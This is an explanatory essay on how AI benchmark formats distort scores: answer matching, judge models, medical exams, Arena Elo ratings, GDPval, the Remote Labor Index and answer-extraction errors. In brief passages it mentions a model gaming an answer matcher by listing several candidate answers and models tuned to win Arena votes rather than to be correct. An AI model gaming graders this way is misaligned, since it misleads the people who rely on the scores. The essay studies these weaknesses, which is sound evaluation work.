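Removing the options stops a model from exploiting them. But there are many ways to word a correct written answer, and a program that accepts only exact matches with the answer key would reject most of them.

### How answer matching works

Chandak and colleagues hand the comparison to a second language model, a method they call answer matching:

1. The tester removes the options from a multiple-choice question and keeps the text of the correct one as the reference answer.
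2. The model under test sees only the question and writes its own answer.
3. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response matches the reference.
4. The score is the share of responses that match.

A response must contain at least as much information as the reference, so the response "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the reverse. The wording can differ, but numbers must agree to within 1%. The matcher is instructed to judge only whether the response matches the reference, not whether it is correct.

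Testers have traditionally given a judge model the question and the response but no reference answer. The judge has to decide whether the response $R$ belongs to the set of correct answers $A_Q$, which is hard without knowing the answer. A matcher only has to decide whether $R$ means the same as the reference $a$. It can tell that 0.5 km equals 500 m even if it couldn't have solved the problem.

For some tasks, judging an answer directly is easier than matching it to a reference. If a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, a judge can look for a loop, while a matcher with a single reference network would reject most correct answers. Answer matching also doesn't suit translations, summaries or computer code, which can be good in many ways.

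### Testing the graders

Chandak and colleagues first compared graders on the hardest problems in MATH, a dataset of mathematics problems whose final answers a rule-based program can check. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answer the problems, and they treated the program's verdicts as correct. For multiple choice, they used an existing multiple-choice version of the dataset.

Raw agreement with the truth can be misleading. If a model is right 70% of the time, a useless grader that accepts everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time. The researchers therefore used Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Let $P_o$ be the observed agreement, and let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of responses that the two graders accept. Then

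$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2.$$

π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the grader that accepts everything, $P_e$ is 0.745 and π is −0.18. The last column of the table converts each reported π into the approximate share of problems the grader misjudged.

| Method | Scott's π | Disagreement with the truth |
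|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 as matcher (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 | 1% |
| Qwen3 as matcher (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, no reference answer | 0.72 | 14% |
| Model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 | 28% |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 | 34% |

When given the reference answer, a tiny model graded far better than a model about 400 times its size did without it. The figure for multiple choice is low because Qwen2.5-7B got different problems right when it saw the options, not because of bad grading, since checking a letter is trivial. In 85% of the disagreements, it got the problem right with options and wrong without them.

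In the fourth row, the model scored about 50% when it had to accept or reject each option separately, almost the same as the 52% it earned by writing its own answers. But the two methods disagreed on more than a quarter of the problems, so a format can give the right average without accurately showing which problems the model can solve.

No program can check the written answers to most questions in MMLU-Pro or in GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. For each benchmark, two of the researchers therefore graded about 800 responses from four models by hand, using web searches and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question, where they graded all four models' responses together. The larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came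 close. Judges without a reference answer did worse, and in over 80% of their errors, the strongest of these judges accepted a wrong answer.

The human graders also compared each response with the reference answer, so their agreement with the matchers shows that the matchers compare texts as a careful person would. If the reference is wrong, both will make the same mistake.

The researchers also did not test whether a model could game the matcher. The matching rules allow a response to contain additional correct answers, so a model might list several candidates in case one is accepted. Chandak and colleagues suggest publishing multiple-choice scores alongside the answer-matching scores, since a model that does well only under answer matching would be suspicious.

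Without answer options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% across the 17 models, and the best model scored 60%. These models were available by mid-2025, so the 60% doesn't measure what current models can do. The result still shows that a benchmark can look nearly solved with options and leave plenty of room for improvement without them.

### Questions that need their options

Some questions make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following options is correct?" Others have several good answers until the options narrow them down. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek v3 screen the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, and it kept about 5,500. Human graders then rejected 307 of a sample of 800 because the question was too vague without its options or had more than one right answer. They rejected 72 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions for the same reasons.

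The fall of more than 20% on GPQA-Diamond was measured on the same 126 questions in both formats. All of them had passed the screening, so questions that can't be answered without options can't explain much of the fall. But the questions that pass aren't typical. In MMLU-Pro, the screening removed a large share of the questions on law, psychology and history and left mostly science, engineering and mathematics, where answers are often single numbers. The gap for legal questions could be larger or smaller, and we can't tell which from this test.

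A tester who skips the screening gets a gap that mixes several things together. Suppose a model can produce the right answer to 70% of a test's questions. One question in ten is unanswerable without its options, and the grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers. The measured score without options is then 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%. If the model scores 85% with four options, the gap is 25 points, which breaks down as follows:

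- about 10 points come from unanswerable questions and strict grading;
- 7.5 points come from blind guessing on the 30% of questions the model can't answer;
- 7.5 points come from using the options in other ways, such as elimination.

Wrong answer keys also widen the gap between scores with and without options. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares scores on the same calculation problems, once with options and once with the model writing a short program to compute the answer. An audit found defects in 19 of the 67 problem templates. Removing them raised accuracy without options by 6 to 18 points but accuracy with options by only 2 to 6, so the defects had caused some of the original gap. When the key is wrong, a correct calculation is marked as an error, but a model that sees the options can still choose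 the keyed one. The options also hid real failures, because in problems with several parts, a single letter could earn full credit even if the model's program got one of the quantities wrong.

The cleanest recent comparison uses news questions. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, on facts the BBC had just reported. Each answer was something specific, such as a date, a place or a figure, so most of the questions should make sense without options. On one day in April 2026, they asked the questions in both formats, which gave 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with five options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three models did the grading.

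All three graders gave the same verdict on 95% of the answers, so inconsistent grading can't explain a 16-point gap. Blind guessing would account for about 6 of those points. The other 10 or so probably come mostly from the models' use of the options, although all three graders could be too strict.

Options can also suggest an answer that a model might not think of by itself. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models notice corrupted inputs. When the inputs are most heavily corrupted, the right response is to decline to answer, and one of the options is "cannot be determined". Two Qwen models scored 57% to 72% on these questions with the options and only 8% to 22% without them.

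### Medical exams with and without options

AI models have earned some of their most impressive multiple-choice scores on licensing exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese national medical exam.

*Assessing ChatGPT 4.0’s Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)* tested the older GPT-4 on 191 questions. Without options, its accuracy fell from 90% to 73% on questions that needed one step of reasoning and from 84% to 57% on questions that needed several steps. But the graders often couldn't classify the written answers as right or wrong. On questions about managing a patient's condition, they marked 51% of the answers correct, 16% incorrect and 33% indeterminate. If every indeterminate answer were acceptable, the score would be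 84%. There are often several sensible ways to treat a patient, and a test-taker can see from the options which one the examiner has in mind.

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, in which average accuracy fell by about 31 percentage points without the options. All twelve models lost at least about 24 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, did best without the options, but its accuracy still fell from 90% to about 66%.

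Two versions of MedGemma, a model Google trained for medicine, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes a model rely more on the options. Their own results are a reason to doubt this. On MedBullets, the newest of the three question sets, two general-purpose models lost the most, and the smaller MedGemma lost 28.4 points, close to the average.

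Strict grading is probably a minor cause of the 31-point drop. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each answer with the key, much as in answer matching, and a veterinarian who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with all 25 rejections among them. With a sample that small, the true share of wrongful rejections could still be as high as about 11%, and correcting them would add roughly 5 points to the average score without options.

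Question selection is harder to rule out, because the researchers didn't screen the questions and an answer can be medically sound without matching the answer key. The 31 points are therefore best read as an upper estimate of what the options contribute.

The models may also have reasoned less when they had no options. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question in the multiple-choice test, counting prompt and response, but only about 530 without options. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from about 1,600 to 490. Shorter prompts account for some of this. The options themselves may also add tokens, since Chandak and colleagues found that models often solve a problem first and then go through the options if none fits. But if a model reasoned less about the open question, part of its loss is unrelated to recognizing answers, and asking it to reason at length might recover that part.

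The study has no human score without the options, so its results also don't show that the models fall below human experts in that format. The best models beat an expert score of 87% on the US licensing questions, but that is a multiple-choice score, and doctors would presumably lose points without the options too.

### When a member of the public asks

Patients don't give a model answer options or a neatly written case. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized study that makes it possible to separate how much performance is lost because of the question format from how much is lost because of the user. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about everyday health problems and asked them to name the relevant medical conditions and decide what kind of care to seek. Some participants consulted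 GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

Nobody saw a list of conditions to choose from, so the first task was free response for models and people alike. The share of cases with at least one relevant condition fell in two stages:

| Who named the condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model, given the full written scenario | 94.9% |
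| The model, in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% |

About 26 points disappeared because the model didn't get the facts it needed or misunderstood them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out important information. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

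Participants lost at least another 30 points because they didn't adopt the model's suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 39% were relevant, which is little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

The scoring somewhat exaggerates the overall loss. It counted an answer as right if any condition in it appeared on a list compiled by four doctors. This favors longer answers, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Still, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, so the models' help was worse than an ordinary search.

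Everyone chose the level of care from the same five options, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time, and their users less than 44.2%. Users were therefore less accurate than the models alone both with and without options. A test without options wouldn't have predicted this, because the models did very well on these common conditions without options when they had the full scenario.

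Multiple-choice scores also didn't predict how well users performed. The researchers tested the models on 236 licensing questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic while its users scored below 20%. That difference combines the effects of the options, the different questions and the user. Simulated patients played by a language model didn't predict users' performance either. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

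*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a "preformulation gap" between a tidy test case and what a patient actually types. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which includes asking about symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned. In a classic study the paper cites, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. Exam questions already include most of the information a doctor would gather this way, even when the answer options are removed.

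Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing information. The loss also depends on the user. In a 2026 trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, versus 32.4% for those without it. Medical students know which facts matter and can judge a suggestion, which may explain why they gained so much when the public gained nothing. But the trials used different cases, which may also account for some of the difference.

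### Whether the ranking survives

Defenders of multiple choice can argue that it inflates every model's score. Someone choosing between two models mainly needs to know which is better, and an extra 15 points for both doesn't change their order.

There is decent evidence that models rank similarly with and without answer options. In the news test, the six chatbots came out in the same order both ways, whichever model did the grading, although the gap between their two scores ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the ability of 189 models from their responses to 31,554 multiple-choice questions, then compared the resulting order with the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes on their written responses. The rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

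A high correlation is easier to get when the models differ a lot, because almost any sensible test will rank a leading model above one that is three years old. Fei and colleagues also went beyond the ordinary score by accounting for which wrong options a model leans toward.

Among models with closer scores, the order can change. When Chandak and colleagues switched to answer matching, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Replacing one matcher with another caused no significant changes, so the format mattered more than the choice of grader. The choice of questions also mattered, since Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropped sharply on the full MMLU-Pro sample but not on the screened questions.

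*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker agreement for questions about images. The researchers ranked seven models on three datasets, with and without answer options. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.09, 0.52 and 0.67, so the two formats agreed on roughly 55%, 76% and 83% of pairs. On the dataset with the lowest agreement, trivial layout changes, such as labeling the options "A." instead of "(a)" and separating them with commas instead of line breaks, moved one model from near the bottom to the top. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from errors caused by the layout of the options. The researchers also didn't systematically check the model that graded the written answers.

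A model's gain or loss from removing the options doesn't seem to be a stable trait. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had language models write both multiple-choice and open questions about recent documents. Gemma-3 27B ranked in the middle on the multiple-choice questions, but it and Gemma-3 12B beat every other model on the open ones. The opposite happened to Gemma-3 27B on MMLU-Pro. However, the open questions weren't just the multiple-choice ones with the options removed, so the difference may lie in the questions. A buyer can't correct a multiple-choice ranking by assuming that a model family always does better or worse without options.

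Multiple choice can also fail to rank the best models. On the Japanese exam, all four models scored close to 100%, so none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

Even with a correct ranking, a news publisher doesn't know whether the best chatbot is accurate enough to put in front of readers. In the news test, the ranking stayed the same while the average error rate rose from 13% to about 29%. A publisher who would accept the first rate might well reject the second. Accuracy in actual use may be lower still, because people don't always ask well-formed questions. When Suzgun and colleagues added subtle false premises to their questions, models that had scored between 88% and 96% fell to between 19% and 70%.

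## What win rates and preference ratings can and cannot show

Answer matching needs a reference answer, which a sales presentation or a letter of complaint doesn't have. Testers often show a judge two versions instead and ask which is better. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons that its output wins. Unlike pairwise accuracy, it involves no known right answer, so the judge may be choosing between two excellent outputs or two useless ones.

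### From votes to ratings

To rank many models at once, testers turn the votes into one rating per model, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$, and the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\theta_j-\theta_i}}.$$

A program then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Two models that were never paired can still be compared if they faced some of the same opponents.

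Most leaderboards convert the strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The formula is the same except for its units:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, a lead of 200 means 76%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating changes none of the predictions, and the leaderboard's operators can set the zero point wherever they like. Neither a rating of 1,500 nor first place is evidence that a model's work is good enough to use.

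The win rate also depends on the prompts. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an average over a chosen mix of prompts. In the paper's example, a model wins 90% of the time on one prompt and 60% on another, which gives 75% if both count equally. With the same two models, the win rate would be 67.5% if the second kind of prompt were three times as common as the first.

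### Winning 80% of the time and failing most jobs

Suppose judges compare two models on 100 jobs.

| | Judges prefer A | Judges prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither output is good enough | 70 | 18 |
| Only A's output is good enough | 10 | 0 |
| Only B's output is good enough | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

Model A wins 80% of its comparisons with model B, which puts it 241 Elo points ahead. But A completes 10 of the 100 jobs, and B completes 2. Most of A's wins come from jobs where both models failed and A's output was judged less bad.

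Now suppose that both outputs were good enough on the 88 jobs in the first row, and the judges voted as before. The 241-point lead stays the same, but A now completes 98 jobs and B completes 90. Someone who sees only the ratings can't tell these two situations apart.

A model that wins 80% of comparisons may complete fewer jobs than its rival. Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 jobs. Both produce good enough outputs on 80 of them, but A's are a little better, so A wins those comparisons. A fails the other 20 and B doesn't, so B completes all 100 jobs and A completes 80.

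### Arena and its critics

Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena, is the best-known ranking of this kind. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad".

The "both are bad" option does collect information about absolute quality. However, the rating code that Arena's operators published in its early years treats it as an ordinary tie, worth half a win to each model. Two models that always tie with each other therefore get the same rating whether their answers are superb or terrible. Publishing the share of "both are bad" votes would help, but this share also depends on the opponents. A weak model that mostly faces strong ones will rarely get one, because the other answer is usually fine.

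Users may also vote for an answer because of how it looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on Arena, examined this in *Does style matter?* (2024). They added the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\theta_j-\theta_i-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ lists the differences, such as how much longer the first answer is, and $\mathbf{w}$ measures how strongly each one sways voters. Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold text. With the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena made the correction its default in 2025. But it can overcorrect, since the extra content in a longer answer sometimes makes it better.

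Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, optimized for conversation, reached second place on Arena. When the operators added the version Meta had released, it came 32nd.

That month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's rules favored a few large companies, mainly because they could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training mix raised its win rate on a set of Arena-like prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%.

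Arena's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, so a company can't simply advertise its best private result. They said any developer could submit models for testing, and that trying several versions helps companies find the one people prefer. They also pointed out that the training experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, rather than human votes.

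The harm from private testing alone seems limited. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, each in 3,000 comparisons with similarly strong opponents. Chance errors in each rating would be about 6 points, and the highest of the 27 ratings would be about 13 points too high on average. That adds only about two percentage points to the expected win rate, and the error shrinks as new votes come in after release. Unequal access to data seems the more serious complaint. The experiment is decent evidence that the data helps a model please Arena users, because Arena-Hard's prompts came from them, though the operators are right that Arena-Hard and Arena are different.

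### When ratings agree with the answer key

Concerns about style would matter less if the preferred answers were also correct. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this on five benchmarks with known answers. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, collected written answers from 10 to 27 models per benchmark, and showed the answers in pairs to a judge model that had no answer key. The judge had to pick the answer it was more confident was correct.

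On four of the five benchmarks, the Bradley-Terry ranking put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order compared with the ranking by accuracy. On the fifth, a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, it put 20% in the wrong order. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, got only 4.9% of those questions right itself. But when it marked each answer as right or wrong instead of comparing two answers, the resulting ranking had 38% of pairs in the wrong order. A judge that doesn't know the answer can apparently still tell which of two answers is more likely to be right.

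In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to use other cues. One cue was whether a model kept going after its final answer and repeated itself. Weaker models did this more often, so the cue usually favored the better model, even when it had nothing to do with the question. Correcting for length and formatting barely changed the rankings.

Remeli and Hardt make a good case that comparisons can rank models by accuracy without an answer key. The result may not carry over to Arena, where many prompts have no single right answer and developers have a reason to optimize for votes. Their experiment included no models tuned to win comparisons. The result also concerns only the order of the models, and as Remeli and Hardt acknowledge, a ranking can't reveal "collective incompetence", in which every model fails the task.

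### Comparing models with professionals

A win rate is more informative if one of the two contestants is a professional whose work is known to be acceptable. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses this approach. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). A task takes an expert about seven hours on average and results in a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a report or a set of slides.

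For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because some models have a recognizable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better. Because this figure counts a tie as a full success, 50% does not mean parity. If two equally good workers tie in 10% of comparisons, each wins or ties 55% of the time. Readers also overlook the ties. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, for example, reports that raters preferred the model in 47% of cases, but that figure includes cases where they found the work equally good.

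Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they called its work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings, including about 3% where they called it catastrophic. In another 23%, they preferred the model's version. In the remaining ratings, nearly half, the model's work was usable but the professional's was stronger. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so at most about 18% of its work both lost and was unfit for use. The other 82% or so includes some work that a demanding employer would still send back.

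Because the comparison is with a person, the win rate can also help estimate time savings, which an Elo lead over another model can't do. Suppose an expert reviews the model's work, uses it if it is better than what they would have produced, and otherwise does the whole task themselves. A review took 109 minutes on average and the task took 404, so using the model breaks even at a win rate of about 27%, ignoring the few minutes the model takes. By this calculation, GPT-5 made experts 1.12 times as fast, while GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, slowed them down.

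Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons in December 2025, and that GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0% in March 2026. But some newer results compare models only with each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 an Elo rating of 1861 on GDPval-AA v2, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, over 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. With that lead, Opus 5 should win at least about 64% of comparisons between the two. An employer can't tell from it how often either model matches a professional.

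The model with the higher rating may also be worse at following instructions. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 1,800 and Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1,785 on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work. Yet Fable meets the test's written requirements more often. The 15-point difference is small, equivalent to Opus winning 52% of comparisons.

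### Would a client accept the work?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 freelance projects, from architecture and product design to video and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Most came from freelancers who had done the work for pay. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which a model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it.

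When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Some of that gain came from better tools. For the July tests, the researchers gave the models more professional software, larger budgets, and a second agent that criticized the work before submission. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparisons, in which Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, compared with about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

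Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) rates models against each other on the Elo scale, with the human freelancers fixed at 1,000. It notes that these ratings rose steadily while the models still failed nearly all the projects. Early results show how this can happen. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects (about six) and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 0.83% (about two). If those are their chances of beating the freelancer, the Elo formula puts Manus about 190 points ahead and predicts that Manus would win 75% of comparisons between the two.

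### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the projects on the RLI. Both benchmarks compare the model's work with a professional's and count ties as successes, so the gap probably doesn't reflect a difference between winning a comparison and finishing a job. The RLI also requires work that a client would accept, but this should rarely change a verdict, because work as good as an acceptable freelancer's version should be acceptable too.

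| | GDPval | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Design, 3D models, video, audio, data |
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Does the grader know which work is the model's? | Not officially | Yes |
| Best score at release | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| A later score | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 41.3% (Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

One remaining difference in format is that GDPval's graders saw unlabeled work, while the RLI's evaluators knew which version came from the AI and used the freelancer's as their reference. This may have made the RLI's evaluators stricter. To measure the effect, someone would have to grade the same work under both sets of instructions.

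The kind of work probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval concentrates on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, where models were already strong. Models' early successes on the RLI included reports, data retrieval, and audio and image generation. Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete work, such as missing files or videos that stopped too early, in 35.7%. A blind grader would also notice these serious faults.

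Project length is a less convincing explanation. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI didn't fall as the time a professional needed went up. The models couldn't do some jobs that people finish quickly, such as transcribing music, but they needed only minutes for some that take people a long time.

The instructions may also contribute. Windfall Trust argues that GDPval's detailed task descriptions favor AI, whereas real freelance briefs give less detail. GDPval's own results offer some support for this, since GPT-5 did worse after the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length. But the RLI's researchers reviewed each brief to make sure it contained enough information to finish the project.

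Whether a model does well at work also depends on the employer's standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### Choosing a judge model

Human grading is slow and expensive, so testers would like to use a language model as the judge. The Center for AI Safety built one for the RLI and adjusted its threshold until its overall success rate matched the human verdicts on four older models. The judge then ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it credited GPT-5.5 with completing 17.9% of the projects, when human evaluators accepted 6.25%, and Opus 4.8 with 18.8%, when they accepted 8.3%.

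In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that didn't match the picture. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it. A judge that can't do this reliably will overrate AI models that are good at making attractive pictures.

Testers usually choose a judge model by checking how often it agrees with human raters. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that this method can select the wrong judge when raters must pick a single answer and more than one is reasonable. They call this rating format forced choice too, although no answer is known to be right.

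Suppose people rate 100 online comments as toxic or not toxic. The answer is clear for 60 of them, and either answer is reasonable for the other 40, but people say "toxic" for those when they have to choose. Judge X gets all 60 clear comments right and calls the borderline ones "not toxic", so it agrees with people 60% of the time. Judge Y calls the borderline ones "toxic" and gets 10 clear comments wrong, so it agrees 90% of the time. A tester who picks the judge that agrees with people more often will choose Y, although Y made ten real mistakes and X made none.

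The remedy is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The usual method selected a judge that performed as much as 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable answers. Win rates have the same weakness, since a rater who finds two outputs equally good may have to name a winner, and a judge model may break such ties differently from people.

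### The Turing test

In the three-party version of the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person, a forced choice with a known right answer. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used five-minute conversations. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to play a particular kind of young person, and 36% of the time without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

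If a machine were impossible to tell from a person, interrogators would pick it as the human 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so they detected a difference but misinterpreted it. Anyone who had reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. In the normal model, this corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.87 in the wrong direction. GPT-4.5 therefore fitted the interrogators' idea of a human better than the real people did, at least for five minutes. The result also depends on how the machine presents itself, since the same model performed differently with and without the persona.

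The forced choice also hides how convincing each conversation partner was. An interrogator who thinks both sound like machines still has to call one of them human. In an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, interrogators talked to one partner at a time and decided whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and real people only 67% of the time.

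## When a restricted format makes a model look weaker

The formats covered so far mostly raise a model's score, but a restricted format can also lower it. A model that can answer a question correctly can still lose the point because the scoring program parses its reply incorrectly, the right option is in a position the model tends not to choose, or the rules give no credit for getting four out of five parts right.

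### Answers that the grading program misreads

In a multiple-choice test, the tester has to work out which letter the model picked. This is easy if the reply is just "C". But models often do better if they reason first, and the letter may then appear anywhere in several paragraphs. Many testers use a program that searches for set phrases such as "The answer is", and a model gets no credit for a correct answer if the program finds none of them.

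In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) gave eight small models 5,700 questions from a corrected version of MMLU. A program that extracted answers from the replies put the models' average accuracy at 57.7% when they had to use a fixed format and 57.6% when they reasoned first, so reasoning seemed not to help. But the program found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned replies. When a language model trained to extract answers read the same replies, average accuracy was 58.0% with the fixed format and 60.3% with reasoning.

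Some of that increase may be undeserved. The researchers also wrote 1,000 replies that argued for one option and then picked another. Human readers would reject these replies as invalid, but the better of the two extraction models accepted 98% of them. When a reply contained no clear choice, the extraction models sometimes answered the question themselves.

Another method ignores the written reply and checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability as its first token. In one example from Molfese and colleagues, a model wrote a paragraph beginning "A desert environment" and concluded that the answer was C, but the first-token method recorded A. When models could answer in their own words, this method agreed with human readers less often than the phrase-searching program did. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that when the first token and the written answer disagree, the written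 answer is less affected by changes to the question.

### Option order

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes how Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, and the researchers rotated them so that "heat" appeared once in each position. The model picked A every time, so it was right once and wrong three times.

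The model still took the content into account. When "heat" was at B or C, the model gave it a 44% probability and the option at A 56%. With "heat" at D, the split was 32% to 68%. The wrong option at A was different each time, so adding up the probabilities over all four orders puts "heat" clearly first. The model's preference for A hid a correct answer here, but it would have raised the model's score on a test where A was usually right.

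Trying every rotation takes four requests per question instead of one, and it doesn't always help, since a model can choose the same wrong answer in every order. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) compared several such methods and found that making a model less sensitive to order didn't reliably make it more accurate. Consistency and accuracy both improved in some cases and both got worse in others.

### Wrong answer keys

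An error in the answer key can lower scores in any format. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic benchmark. It confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. On average, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions that had contained errors.

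Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of questions, and a model loses the point whenever it answers one of those questions correctly. If the model is right half the time, about 5% of its apparent errors are really correct answers. If it is right 95% of the time, about half of its apparent errors are really correct answers.

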